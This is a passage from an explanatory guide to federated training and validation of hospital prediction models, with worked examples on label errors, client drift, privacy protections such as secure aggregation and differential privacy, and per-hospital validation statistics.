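**Training.** Hospitals A, B and C train the model, so it learns from 100 sick patients at C whom the data describe as healthy. Take a group of patients whose true risk is 20% at every hospital. C has 13.3% of the training records and sees a risk of only 10%, so the average the model learns is about

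$$0.867 \times 20\% + 0.133 \times 10\% \approx 18.7\%$$

That error is small, but it grows if the model can identify which patients come from C, as the pneumonia model could distinguish Mount Sinai from the NIH. If C is the only hospital that never measures lactate, the model may learn to halve its predicted risk when a lactate result is missing. It would then predict half the true risk at hospital E if E doesn't measure lactate either.

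**Testing.** Now suppose the model is in fact good. At D it catches 80 of the 100 true cases and raises 490 false alarms among the other 4,900 patients. If the billing codes miss cases at random, D's staff will measure this:

| Measure at hospital D | With correct labels | With billing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Alarms that are right | 80 of 570 (14%) | 40 of 570 (7%) |
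| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| Average predicted risk | 2% | 2% |
| Observed rate | 2% | 1% |

Sensitivity and AUROC hardly change, so a validator who checks only those will miss the problem. But the model appears to predict twice the observed risk, and halving every prediction at D to match would make a correct model inaccurate.

Billing codes rarely miss cases at random and are more likely to miss mild ones. If a model catches 48 of 50 severe cases and 32 of 50 mild ones, and the codes record only the severe cases, the measured sensitivity is 96% instead of 80%.

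C and D could best fix this by applying the laboratory definition too, if they have the results. This would also give them an onset time, which a billing code lacks. Clinicians should then read some charts to confirm the labels. D's clinicians would learn more from admissions where the laboratory value meets the definition but nobody entered a code than from a random sample of uncoded admissions. Only about 1% of D's uncoded admissions are missed cases, so a random sample of 200 would contain about two.

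### Training when labels cannot match

Sometimes nobody can relabel the data, for example because hospitals have spent years marking different findings on their X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh, Isfort and colleagues (2022) proposed sharing only part of the network in such cases (*Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels*). The hospitals jointly train the layers that extract features from an image, but each keeps its own final layer, which turns those features into its own labels.

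They tested this on 695,000 chest X-rays from five institutions. In one experiment, they trained jointly on a set of 2,000 images and a set of 122,294 that had no labels in common. This raised the AUROC on the smaller set's labels from 0.86 to 0.90. When the smaller set had 15,000 images, the gain was 0.01. When they trained on all five datasets together, AUROC rose by between 0.002 and 0.018 on three and didn't change significantly on the other two. They ran all the experiments within one institution's network. They compared the method with training on each dataset alone, so the results don't show whether it beats relabelling.

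The method suits hospitals that label different things, but it would not correct C's billing codes, because C's final layer would learn to predict what C bills for. Hospital E would have to use the final layer from A or B, and its staff would need to know why.

### Errors that produce no warning

Software stops when a file is missing or a column has the wrong name, but it usually keeps running when the values are wrong but have the right shape. FLIP's sideways X-rays came from a tutorial whose preprocessing code swapped the rows and columns of each image, which still left a valid grid of numbers. FLIP's developers now automatically test every change to the tutorials by comparing each tutorial's preprocessed images with the original DICOM pixels. Since September 2026 they have also run all the tutorials on both training engines before each release.

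Those tests protect the shared code. They can't detect a scanner at hospital C that stores images in an unusual way, so each hospital needs checks of its own:

| Error | What the model receives | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Creatinine 88 times too high | Compare medians between hospitals |
| Blanks stored as zeros | Patients with a blood pressure of zero | Count impossible values |
| Wrong timestamp | Results from after the prediction | Count predictors reported after hour 24 |
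| Incomplete outcome codes | Sick patients labelled healthy | Compare rates, then read charts |
| Rotated images | Sideways X-rays | Look at images just before they enter the model |

A difference between hospitals is a reason to investigate because it may be an error. Some differences are real, though, and the training method has to account for them.

Hospitals should also check for empty tables. Of the six CODA hospitals that had supplied patients, one had converted all seven types of record, three had converted five, one had converted two and one had converted only one. That last hospital had 6,985 patients with one entry each. It would count as a connected site, but a model could learn almost nothing there. Mullie and colleagues call conversion to FHIR the biggest barrier their hospitals faced.

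DataTools4Heart, an EU-funded cardiology project, faces such problems at a larger scale. In September 2026, ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported that seven hospitals in seven countries were testing the project's platform on real records. The team had changed its import tools to catch inconsistencies and coding errors earlier, and was comparing several ways to handle missing data. The European Society of Cardiology, which is involved in the project, had expected the first clinical analysis to start by mid-2025, so the project seems to be running late. The project has not reported how many errors the tools catch or how well any model performs on the cleaned data.

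### Freezing a version, and who pays

Once the checks pass, the hospitals freeze the dataset. Otherwise hospital B might add late billing codes halfway through training, and nobody could reproduce the result. A frozen version includes the written definitions, the mapping files, the conversion program, the release of each vocabulary and the date each hospital extracted its records. The Dutch team kept its mapping files under version control and recorded the program and vocabulary versions inside each database. If a hospital finds an error later, it should issue a new version instead of editing the old one.

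One central team could do all the mapping. *The European medical information framework* describes how a single team converted nine databases to OMOP, which reduced inconsistent choices, though the team had to work closely with each data custodian. Under federated learning, outsiders usually can't open the records, so local staff have to do much of the mapping. Of the 31 systems that Garcia-Dias and colleagues compared, 16, including all eight training engines, prescribe no data format and leave the conversion to each hospital.

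Research grants often cover the cost of making records comparable. The Dutch consortium had money from ZonMw, a public research funder, and the charity Alzheimer Nederland. The cost depends more on the number of variables and computer systems than on the number of patients, so D's 5,000 admissions may take nearly as much work as A's 40,000. Paying hospitals per record would give A eight times as much as D for a similar job, so a fixed sum for each hospital would be fairer.

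Someone at each hospital also has to be accountable for the result. A clinician should sign off on the outcome definition and the chart review, and the data manager should sign off on the mappings and checks. The university should not start training until it has both signatures from each of hospitals A, B and C. Hospital D's staff should sign before they see any of the model's scores, so that nobody is tempted to revise the labels after a disappointing result.

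## Training the model and protecting patient information

Hospitals A, B and C have signed off on their data, so the university can start training. The records stay at the hospitals, but in every training round the hospitals send out numbers calculated from them. The partners have to plan the training and its privacy protections together, because some protections slow training and others make the model less accurate.

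### A run from start to finish

1. **Rehearse.** Hospital A's team runs the whole program on public or simulated records. For high-risk projects, McWeeney treats evidence that the program works on such data as the minimum. FLIP has a simulator that runs the same program with every site on one machine. A rehearsal catches programming errors but can't show how real hospitals differ.
2. **Train in rounds.** The university sends out the model, A, B and C train it locally and return their updates, and the university averages them. Each hospital also returns its performance scores.
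3. **Stop.** Once the model stops improving, the university freezes it and sends it to hospital D for testing.

Training for too many rounds can make the model worse. In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) predicted HIV infection from survey data on men in 13 European cities, treating each city as a separate site. The federated model's AUROC peaked at 0.637 in round 6 and fell to 0.607 by round 30, probably because the model had started to memorise the small local datasets. The team still reported round 30 because they had seen the peak only in the test data, and using those data to pick the best round would have overstated the model's performance.

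Hospitals A, B and C can avoid this by using the 10% of records they reserved for choosing settings. C's portion has only about 20 patients with the complication, too few to judge a round by, but the three portions together have about 150. The hospitals might agree to stop after ten rounds without a fall in their combined error, and to keep the model from the round where that error was lowest. If they write this down before training starts, A's team can't later pick the round that suits A.

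Developers can use the same reserved records to choose the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. When Rahman and colleagues chose it this way, the AUROC after 30 rounds rose from 0.607 to 0.628.

### Why the slowest hospital sets the pace

Each round starts from the average of the previous one, so the hub has to wait for the last update:

$$T_{\text{round}} \approx \max_k\big(T_{\text{download},k} + T_{\text{training},k} + T_{\text{upload},k}\big) + T_{\text{hub}}$$

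In FLIP's run on AI-generated X-rays, the UK site worked for 129.8 seconds of a typical 745.8-second round and spent the other 83% of the round waiting for the Thai site. Garcia-Dias and colleagues found that the hub's work took 5.9 seconds, most of it spent saving a copy of the model.

The two sites had different graphics cards, and a faster one in the UK would have saved no time. If the Thai machine had been as fast as the UK one, a round would have taken about 138 seconds, and the last 49 rounds would have taken under two hours instead of about ten.

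The first round took 3,830 seconds, and this time the UK site was the slow one because its machine needed one-time setup. A two-round trial would have averaged about 2,290 seconds per round, three times the average for a long run. Hospitals should therefore time the first round separately.

The hub could drop slow hospitals from a round, but the model would then learn less from their patients. The hub could also give slow hospitals less work. The Thai site made five passes over its images per round. A single pass would have taken roughly 150 seconds, so the two sites would have finished at almost the same time, but the Thai images would have had less influence on the model in each round.

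### When hospitals pull the model in different directions

Federated averaging works best when the hospitals' records are similar. When they differ, each hospital's weights move towards values that suit its own patients, which researchers call client drift, and the averaged weights can differ from those that pooled training would produce.

Take a single weight, for the effect of lactate on predicted risk. Suppose A and B measure lactate in every patient, and a value of 0.8 fits their records best. C measures it in only one patient in ten, the sickest, and −0.4 fits its records best. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is

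$$0.867 \times 0.8 + 0.133 \times (-0.4) = 0.64$$

This gives C too much influence, because only 1,000 of its 10,000 admissions contain any information about lactate. Pooled training would weigh those 1,000 against 65,000 at A and B and arrive at 0.78. (This assumes that the error for each measured patient grows with the square of the distance from the best value.) More rounds don't help, since every hospital returns to its own best value each time. Taking one small step per round would lead to 0.78 but need far more rounds.

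Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed a correction called FedProx. Each hospital minimises its own error plus a penalty for moving away from the shared model:

$$h_k(w) = F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the average error at hospital $k$, $w^t$ is the set of shared weights at the start of the round, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the lactate example, C has little evidence to outweigh the penalty and so stays close to the shared value, while A and B can still move it:

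| Penalty $\mu$ | Value the model settles at | Remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain averaging) | 0.64 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 8% |

FedProx's penalty has almost no effect if it is weak and slows training if it is strong. The penalty limits how far the models can diverge when hospitals do different amounts of training, so a slow hospital can return a partly trained model. In the original tests, FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points on highly varied data.

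Later tests of FedProx on health data have found much less benefit. Rahman and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 and got the same AUROC as with plain averaging. *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction* used a penalty of 0.5 on survey data from Ghana. It found a gain of less than 0.005 on a measure that emphasises the rarer outcome, and no significant difference in AUROC. Regional differences in that data had reduced the performance of plain averaging by only about 2%, so FedProx had little to correct.

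FedProx can also make a model less accurate. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, which measured angles of the spine and pelvis, the model trained with plain averaging was off by 5.27 degrees on one angle, and the model trained with FedProx was off by 9.11. Hospitals should start with plain averaging. FedProx is worth trying if they train for many passes over their data between rounds or if some of them often fail to finish a round.

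#### Keeping some layers local

Hospitals with mismatched labels can keep their final layers to themselves, and a similar approach can help when their scanners differ. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} + \beta$$

If hospital C's scanner produces brighter images, its signals have a different mean, and the average of the means of A, B and C suits none of them. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) kept all four quantities ($\gamma$, $\beta$, the mean and the standard deviation) at each site and averaged everything else. This outperformed plain averaging and FedProx on a digit-recognition benchmark and three real-world datasets.

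FedBN suits hospitals that have different scanners but a similar mix of diagnoses. It can't correct inconsistent labels, and it can't be used with models that lack batch-normalization layers, such as sets of decision trees. Hospitals D and E would also receive a network without values for these layers. They would have to set those values using their own patients' data before testing, so their tests would evaluate that step too.

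A more flexible method gives each hospital a blend of its own model $u_k$ and the shared model $w$:

$$v_k = \alpha_k u_k + (1 - \alpha_k)\,w$$

A hospital with unusual patients can use a larger $\alpha_k$. *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026) compared this blend with local normalisation and local final layers on the task of analysing autistic children's behaviour, and the blend consistently did best.

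The simplest option is to finish federated training and then let each hospital train its copy a little longer on its own records. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, tried this with 22,234 HIV patients' records from six clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean. It often helped, though not for every outcome. The clinic in Haiti had 13,456 of the patients and gained almost nothing from collaborating. When the team created increasingly different artificial sites, plain averaging and FedProx both performed worse, and in the most extreme cases models trained at a single site outperformed them.

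Hospital C should also train a model on only its own data, to check whether the shared model is worth using. If all three hospitals adjust their copies of the shared model, they will have three models to validate instead of one.

### What updates and finished models can reveal

An update is a calculation on patient records, and in some cases it can be partly reversed. In a simple model, an update based on one patient is little more than that patient's values multiplied by a single number. An update based on thousands of patients blurs them together, which makes individuals much harder to recover but doesn't guarantee that nobody can. There are three main risks:

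- **Reconstruction.** Someone who sees a hospital's updates works backwards to an approximation of its records. Updates based on few patients are the most exposed.
- **Membership inference.** Someone who has the finished model works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, often because the model fits those records unusually well. If everyone in the training data had HIV, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis.
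- **Memorisation.** A large model stores pieces of its training data and can reproduce them. A language model might repeat a sentence from a doctor's note, and unusual cases are especially at risk.

Rahman and colleagues tested their federated model for membership inference. Their test distinguished training participants from others with an AUROC of 0.559, close to guessing. They caution that the test was weak, so a low score does not prove the model is private.

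Staff at the hub, an intruder there, another hospital or anyone who later receives the model could try to uncover patient information. McWeeney considers a malicious insider at an academic hospital unlikely and worries more about partnerships with outside organisations. An intruder at one hospital could also threaten the privacy of patients at the others, because every hospital that takes part in training receives the shared model.

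### Faulty and hostile participants

A hospital can also damage the model. Suppose A and B return 0.5 for some weight and C, because of a unit error, returns 50. The average becomes

$$0.867 \times 0.5 + 0.133 \times 50 \approx 7.1$$

and all three hospitals start the next round from a useless value. A hostile participant could do the same on purpose by falsifying its records or altering its update. A subtler attacker could leave overall performance intact and make the model fail for one kind of patient, which average scores would not reveal.

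The university can cap how much any hospital changes a weight in one round. With a cap of 0.1, C could move the average by only about 0.013. The university could also take the median, which is 0.5 here. But the median discounts an unusual update in the same way whether it comes from a mistake or from unusual patients. If A, B and C return 0.8, 0.7 and −0.4, the median is 0.7 even if C's result is correct and its patients are simply sicker. The university should therefore call C's data manager before discarding a strange update.

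Each hospital should score the combined model after every round. If the score drops suddenly, something has gone wrong, and the university can return to the previous round's weights while the hospitals look for the cause.

### Hiding updates from the coordinator

Ordinary network encryption protects updates on their way to the hub, but the hub decrypts them on arrival. Three other methods let the hub combine updates without its staff reading them.

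**Secure aggregation** adds random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on −3, and B and C on 2:

| Hospital | Weighted update | Random numbers | What the hub receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.427 | +5 − 3 | 2.427 |
| B | 0.133 | −5 + 2 | −2.867 |
| C | 0.027 | +3 − 2 | 1.027 |
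| Sum | 0.587 | 0 | 0.587 |

The hub gets the correct total but cannot recover any of the three individual updates. The arithmetic takes little time. Rahman and colleagues measured 33.9 milliseconds per round for 13 sites, including network encryption, although their simulation left out the exchange of secret numbers and any recovery from a lost connection. If C disconnects halfway through a round, its random numbers no longer cancel, so a working system needs a way to remove them.

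Secure aggregation protects less in a small group. If B and C share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from the total to find A's. With only two hospitals, as in FLIP's run, each can always work out the other's update. The method also hides errors, because the university can no longer see that C sent 50. Each hospital would have to check its own update before masking it, and a hostile hospital would skip the check.

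**Homomorphic encryption** lets the hub add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the hospitals hold the key, so a hospital that colluded with the hub could read the others' updates. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* measured the overhead in 2021 with a model that outlines the spleen on CT scans. Training took up to 20% longer and each message grew from 19 to 283 megabytes, but accuracy hardly changed.

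NVIDIA ran the server and all the sites on one machine, so the 20% excludes the time to send those larger messages between hospitals. At 100 megabits per second, an upload would take about 23 seconds instead of 1.5. That adds little to a 12-minute round, but it could account for most of the time in a run with short rounds. Encrypting only three important layers cut the messages to 43 megabytes and the extra time to between 0.3% and 5%, but the hub could then read all the other layers.

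Hospitals A to C may prefer decision trees to a neural network. To build trees together, hospitals share summaries of their prediction errors for each range of a variable, such as age 60 to 70. *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version of NVIDIA's tool assumed the participants trusted each other with these summaries. The newer version encrypts them. NVIDIA's *Security for Data Privacy in Federated Learning with CUDA-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* describes the added overhead as minimal for hospitals that hold the same kind of data on different patients.

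**A secure enclave** at the university can average the hospitals' updates where staff can't see them. Unlike secure aggregation, it can also check each update and reject an absurd one, provided the hospitals approved that check in advance. Enclaves at the hospitals can protect the training code and the model from an intruder there. According to McWeeney, NVIDIA is adding support for this to FLARE on ordinary processors and graphics processors.

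### Limiting what the model reveals about one patient

All three methods produce the same model as ordinary averaging, so none of them prevents the finished model from revealing a patient it has memorised. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise during training. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

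$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

Including a record can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$, such as one in 100,000. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give more privacy. The limit is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 2,981 when $\varepsilon = 8$.

Suppose that training without a patient's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that seems to reveal her diagnosis. If her record is included, $\varepsilon = 1$ keeps that chance below about 3 in 10,000, but with $\varepsilon = 8$ it could be as high as 30%. These are worst cases, and real attacks may achieve much less, but the mathematical guarantee alone is weak at $\varepsilon = 8$.

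In the usual method, the hospital calculates how each patient's record would change the model's weights and shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit $C$. It then sums the changes, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and updates the model. The limit prevents any single patient from having a large effect, and the noise obscures the small effect that remains. Each training step can reveal a little more about the patients, so $\varepsilon$ grows with every pass through the data and every round.

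Rahman and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy. They calculated $\varepsilon$ separately for each city and reported the worst:

| $\varepsilon$ in the least protected city | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.628 |
| 22.1 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.523 |

At $\varepsilon = 22.1$ the model lost no accuracy, but the limit $e^{22.1}$ is about four billion, which is too high to protect patients. At 8 the model was no better than those each city trained alone, which averaged 0.565. At 4 and below it was close to guessing. The team's original noise settings gave values from 22 to 224, not the 1 to 8 that a conventional rule of thumb had suggested. Hospitals should therefore ask for the calculated $\varepsilon$ at each site, not the developer's target.

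These results come from a difficult setting, since the cities had only 1,427 training participants in total and the best conventional model on pooled data reached just 0.696. Dataset size affects privacy because each person's data is used in a larger share of the training steps when the dataset is small. At the same noise setting, $\varepsilon$ was 92.9 for a city of 59 people, and the team calculated that it would be 20.4 for 1,000 people and 5.2 for 10,000. Hospital C, with 10,000 admissions, would get much better protection from the same noise than any of those cities.

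The three hospitals still need to measure the loss for their own model. McWeeney suggests trying several values of $\varepsilon$ on similar public data and choosing the lowest that still gives an acceptable model. If no value gives both acceptable privacy and an acceptable model, the hospitals should reconsider the model or whether they need such sensitive data.

Differential privacy also has some less obvious gaps:

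- **Repeat patients.** The definition protects one record. For a patient with three admissions, $\varepsilon = 1$ becomes 3, and the limit rises from 2.7 to about 20. The hospitals can restrict how many admissions each patient contributes.
- **Other outputs.** The guarantee covers only results that include noise. In the HIV study it did not cover the record counts, the alarm threshold or the choice of learning rate, all of which depended on participants' data.
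- **Software conflicts.** The privacy library that Rahman and colleagues used would have silently discarded the FedProx penalty if they had added it in the usual place. They had to apply it after the noise.

### Choosing a combination

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network encryption | Eavesdropping between hospital and hub | The hub reads every update |
| Secure aggregation | The hub reading individual updates | Colluding hospitals, hidden errors, the finished model |
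| Homomorphic encryption | The same | A hospital that colludes with the hub, hidden errors, the finished model |
| Secure enclave | Staff or intruders reading what the machine processes | Flaws in the chip, the finished model |
| Differential privacy | What updates and the finished model reveal about one record | Repeat patients, outputs without noise, lost accuracy |
| Caps or medians | Large errors and crude sabotage | Subtle sabotage; honest but unusual hospitals lose influence |

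For A, B and C, network encryption is essential and secure aggregation adds little overhead. They should agree in advance that if the combined model suddenly gets worse, the university may ask to see the individual updates from that round. Otherwise, a unit error at C could ruin the training run and no one could trace it. They may also need differential privacy, depending on how easily the model could memorise patient data, because hospital E would eventually receive the model.

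### Sharing small additions to a large model

Sending a large model's billions of weights back and forth every round is also slow. Hospitals can instead start from a pretrained model, leave it unchanged and train only a small addition. FLIP's team did this in the UK and Thailand, where the sites trained a new final layer on top of a frozen X-ray model, so their updates were only tens of kilobytes.

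The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is applying the idea to MedGemma, Google's open medical AI model. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, in 2026 the institute is funding Moffitt Cancer Center, Wake Forest, the Medical University of South Carolina and the University of Texas in Houston to share additions to MedGemma that each centre has trained on its own data. The network, called FLAIMME, aims to match cancer patients to clinical trials. It also plans to predict how patients respond to treatment, according to NCI's *Federated Foundational Models* (2026).

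The additions are called LoRA adapters. A layer of a large model is a grid of weights $W$. Instead of changing the whole grid, each centre trains two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,000 by 4,000 grid has 16 million weights. If $B$ is 4,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,000, the centre trains and sends 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Averaging the adapters' $A$ and $B$ grids separately can give the wrong update. Suppose that for one weight, one centre has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both products are 1, so the centres agree on the update. But the $B$s and the $A$s each average to 0, so the product of the averages is also 0. The coordinator can avoid this by averaging the products, or by fixing one of the two grids at the same values at every centre.

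Sharing only an adapter can still expose private information, because the adapter can memorise patient details, especially if it learns from clinical notes. One response is to add noise only to the part of the model that leaves the site. *Fed-XLM-R* does this by applying differential privacy to the adapter of a language model that sorts mental health messages by urgency.

NCI's network has grown slowly. A pilot with Oregon Health & Science University and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia trained and tested models to show that the approach was viable. In 2025 NCI tested connections with three more centres, but only two of those are among the four it funds in 2026. The members are still writing their bylaws and preparing a standard description for each model. The description will list the data the model needs, the hardware it runs on, and how members protect privacy and measure performance,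 so that a centre can judge whether it can train or test the model before committing staff.

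## Validating the model at each hospital

The university has frozen the model that hospitals A, B and C trained, and staff at hospital D are ready to test it. People use "validation" for several kinds of test, each with a different purpose. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that the word "validated" makes a model sound approved, when it may mean only that somebody tested it.

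### What each test can establish

| Test | Patients | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients at a training hospital | The 20% that A, B and C set aside | The model did more than memorise its training records | Whether it works anywhere else |
| A hospital left out of training | All of D's | The model can work at a hospital it has never seen | Whether it works at E |
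| Later patients | Admissions after the training data end | Changes in patients and care have not yet spoiled it | What changes next year |
| Silent use | Current patients, with scores hidden from doctors | The data arrive correctly and in time | Whether doctors respond well to the alarms |
| Live use | Current patients, with alarms visible | Care improves, if there is a fair comparison group | Hospitals with different staff and routines |

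Collins and colleagues think researchers put too much trust in testing a model on patients set aside from the same dataset. If the dataset is small, splitting it leaves too few patients for both training and testing. If it is very large, the model overfits so little that the test adds almost no information. They prefer to leave out one hospital at a time. With three hospitals, A and B would train a model and C would test it, and the process would repeat until each hospital had served as the test site. All three would then train the final model together.

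This makes full use of the records, but A, B and C would need three extra federated training runs. It also tests three trial models rather than the final one, so D's test is still valuable. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* used the method on 1,782 patients at four hospitals. AUROC was 0.769 on the patients the model had learned from and 0.753 on the left-out hospitals. All four hospitals are in one city, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

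Tests on later patients often find that a model's predicted risks are too high or too low, which AUROC does not measure. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate after these operations in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end of that period, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred, although its AUROC had shown no steady decline.

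Live use is the only test of whether patients benefit, but it makes the model's accuracy harder to measure. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and doctors who see the scores prevent half of the expected cases. Ten patients then develop the complication instead of 20, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though it was accurate and useful. The hospitals should therefore measure accuracy before doctors can see the scores. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends testing on past records first, then on later local patients, then silently, with scores hidden from doctors, and only then in live care.

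### An average can hide a failing hospital

Suppose for a moment that D had joined the training after all, and that each of the four hospitals had set aside 20% of its patients. The results might look like this:

| Hospital | Held-out cases | Cases caught | Sensitivity | Margin of error if sensitivity is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 136 | 0.85 | ±0.06 |
| B | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | ±0.08 |
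| C | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | ±0.12 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | ±0.18 |
| All four | 320 | 265 | 0.83 | ±0.04 |

The model misses half of hospital D's cases, even though its combined sensitivity across the four hospitals is 0.83. That figure comes from micro-averaging, which adds up the hospitals' counts before calculating sensitivity. Macro-averaging takes the plain average of the four hospitals' scores, which is 0.76. Fazilati and colleagues recommend macro-averaging when a model must work for small groups as well as large ones. But readers can't tell from either average which hospital has the problem, so the hospitals should always report their four results separately.

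The last column uses the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where $s$ is the sensitivity and $n$ is the number of cases:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 20 cases and a sensitivity of 0.80, the margin is about 0.18 either way. To get it down to 0.05, a hospital needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

cases. At a complication rate of 2%, that means 12,300 admissions, more than twice as many as D has. Even A's held-out patients fall short. Because D stayed out of training, it can use all 100 of its cases, which gives a margin of 0.08.

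A small test can still expose a severe failure. If the model's true sensitivity at D were 0.85, it would catch ten or fewer of 20 cases only about once in 4,000 tests, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. But 20 cases are too few to confirm that the model works well, because even if it had caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity might be anywhere from about 0.6 to above 0.9.

To validate a model, researchers often use at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these rules of thumb only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary. In one of their examples, researchers had tested a back pain model on 53 people, but a precise test would have needed 886.

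### Calibration and subgroups

Checking a model's calibration takes more patients than most people expect. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated Covid model, each on 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. A hospital that ran only one test of this size could easily reject a perfectly calibrated model.

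With 100 cases, D can't draw a reliable calibration curve, but it can compare the predicted and observed totals. An average predicted risk of 2% means 100 expected complications among 5,000 admissions. Chance alone would move the observed number by about 20 either way. D could therefore detect a model that predicts twice the true risk, but not one that is 10% too high.

Even a correct model will have a lower AUROC at D than at A if D's patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, it was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the patients' similarity.

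The hospitals also need to check how the model performs on groups of patients, such as the very old. If 15 of D's 100 cases are over 80, the margin for that group is 0.20, which is too wide to be useful. If 15% of the 300 held-out cases at A, B and C are also over 80, the four hospitals together have 60 such cases and a margin of 0.10. They should combine the groups only after checking that the hospitals' separate results roughly agree, because otherwise the combined figure will hide D's result again.

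It also helps to test the model by comparing patients whom the hospital treated in similar ways. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The model had apparently relied much more on how the hospital handles people with suspected fractures than on the fractures themselves.

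### Choosing thresholds and publishing poor results

D's staff hold the test records and run the test, as the hospitals agreed earlier. They still have to decide when the model should raise an alarm. Riley and colleagues advise settling this with clinicians and patient groups, because it depends on how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more case.

A measure called net benefit puts that judgement into the arithmetic. If doctors would act on any risk above 5%, they are treating one caught case as worth 19 false alarms (95 divided by 5). For a threshold $t$,

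$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{cases caught}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. Suppose, as before, that the model catches 80 of D's 100 cases and raises 490 false alarms. The false alarms cancel out about 26 of the caught cases (490 divided by 19), which leaves a benefit equal to catching 54 cases with no false alarms. Treating all 5,000 patients as high-risk would catch all 100 cases, but the 4,900 false alarms would cancel out 258, so it would be worse than doing nothing.

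Hospitals A, B and C can choose their alarm thresholds on the 10% of records they reserved for settings. D has no such records, and it must not try many thresholds on its test patients and report the best one. It can instead count how many alarms each threshold would raise, without looking at who developed the complication. If its nurses can respond to 570 alarms per 5,000 admissions, D can choose the threshold that raises that many and keep all 100 cases for the test. D should not simply copy A's threshold, because the second Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory.

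Each hospital should see its own results first, to catch technical errors and remove figures that describe only a few patients. Then all four hospitals should see all the results, and so should E before it decides whether to use the model. Hospital A's team has an obvious reason not to want a sensitivity of 0.50 at D disclosed. D's managers may not want it disclosed either, since readers could blame the hospital.

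The four hospitals should agree before the test to publish the results, whatever they are. A hospital could have 30 days to correct an error or protect patients' privacy, but no right to block publication because a score is bad. They should also publish results for every hospital tested. Van Calster and colleagues question journals' demand that each new model come with an external validation, partly because it tempts researchers to report only the hospital where the model did well.

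### How MedPerf runs a test

MedPerf, the open-source evaluation system, turns such a test into a fixed sequence. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe four roles: a benchmark committee that designs the test, data owners, model owners, and a platform provider that runs the central server. A test then proceeds as follows:

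1. **Define the test.** The committee specifies the task, which patients to include, how to label them and which measures to use. It supplies three software packages, which prepare the data, run an example model and calculate the scores. The platform's administrator approves the test.
2. **Prepare the data.** Each hospital runs the first package on its own records. The package converts them, looks for anomalies and produces summary statistics. If the hospital agrees, these statistics go to the server, but the records stay where they are.
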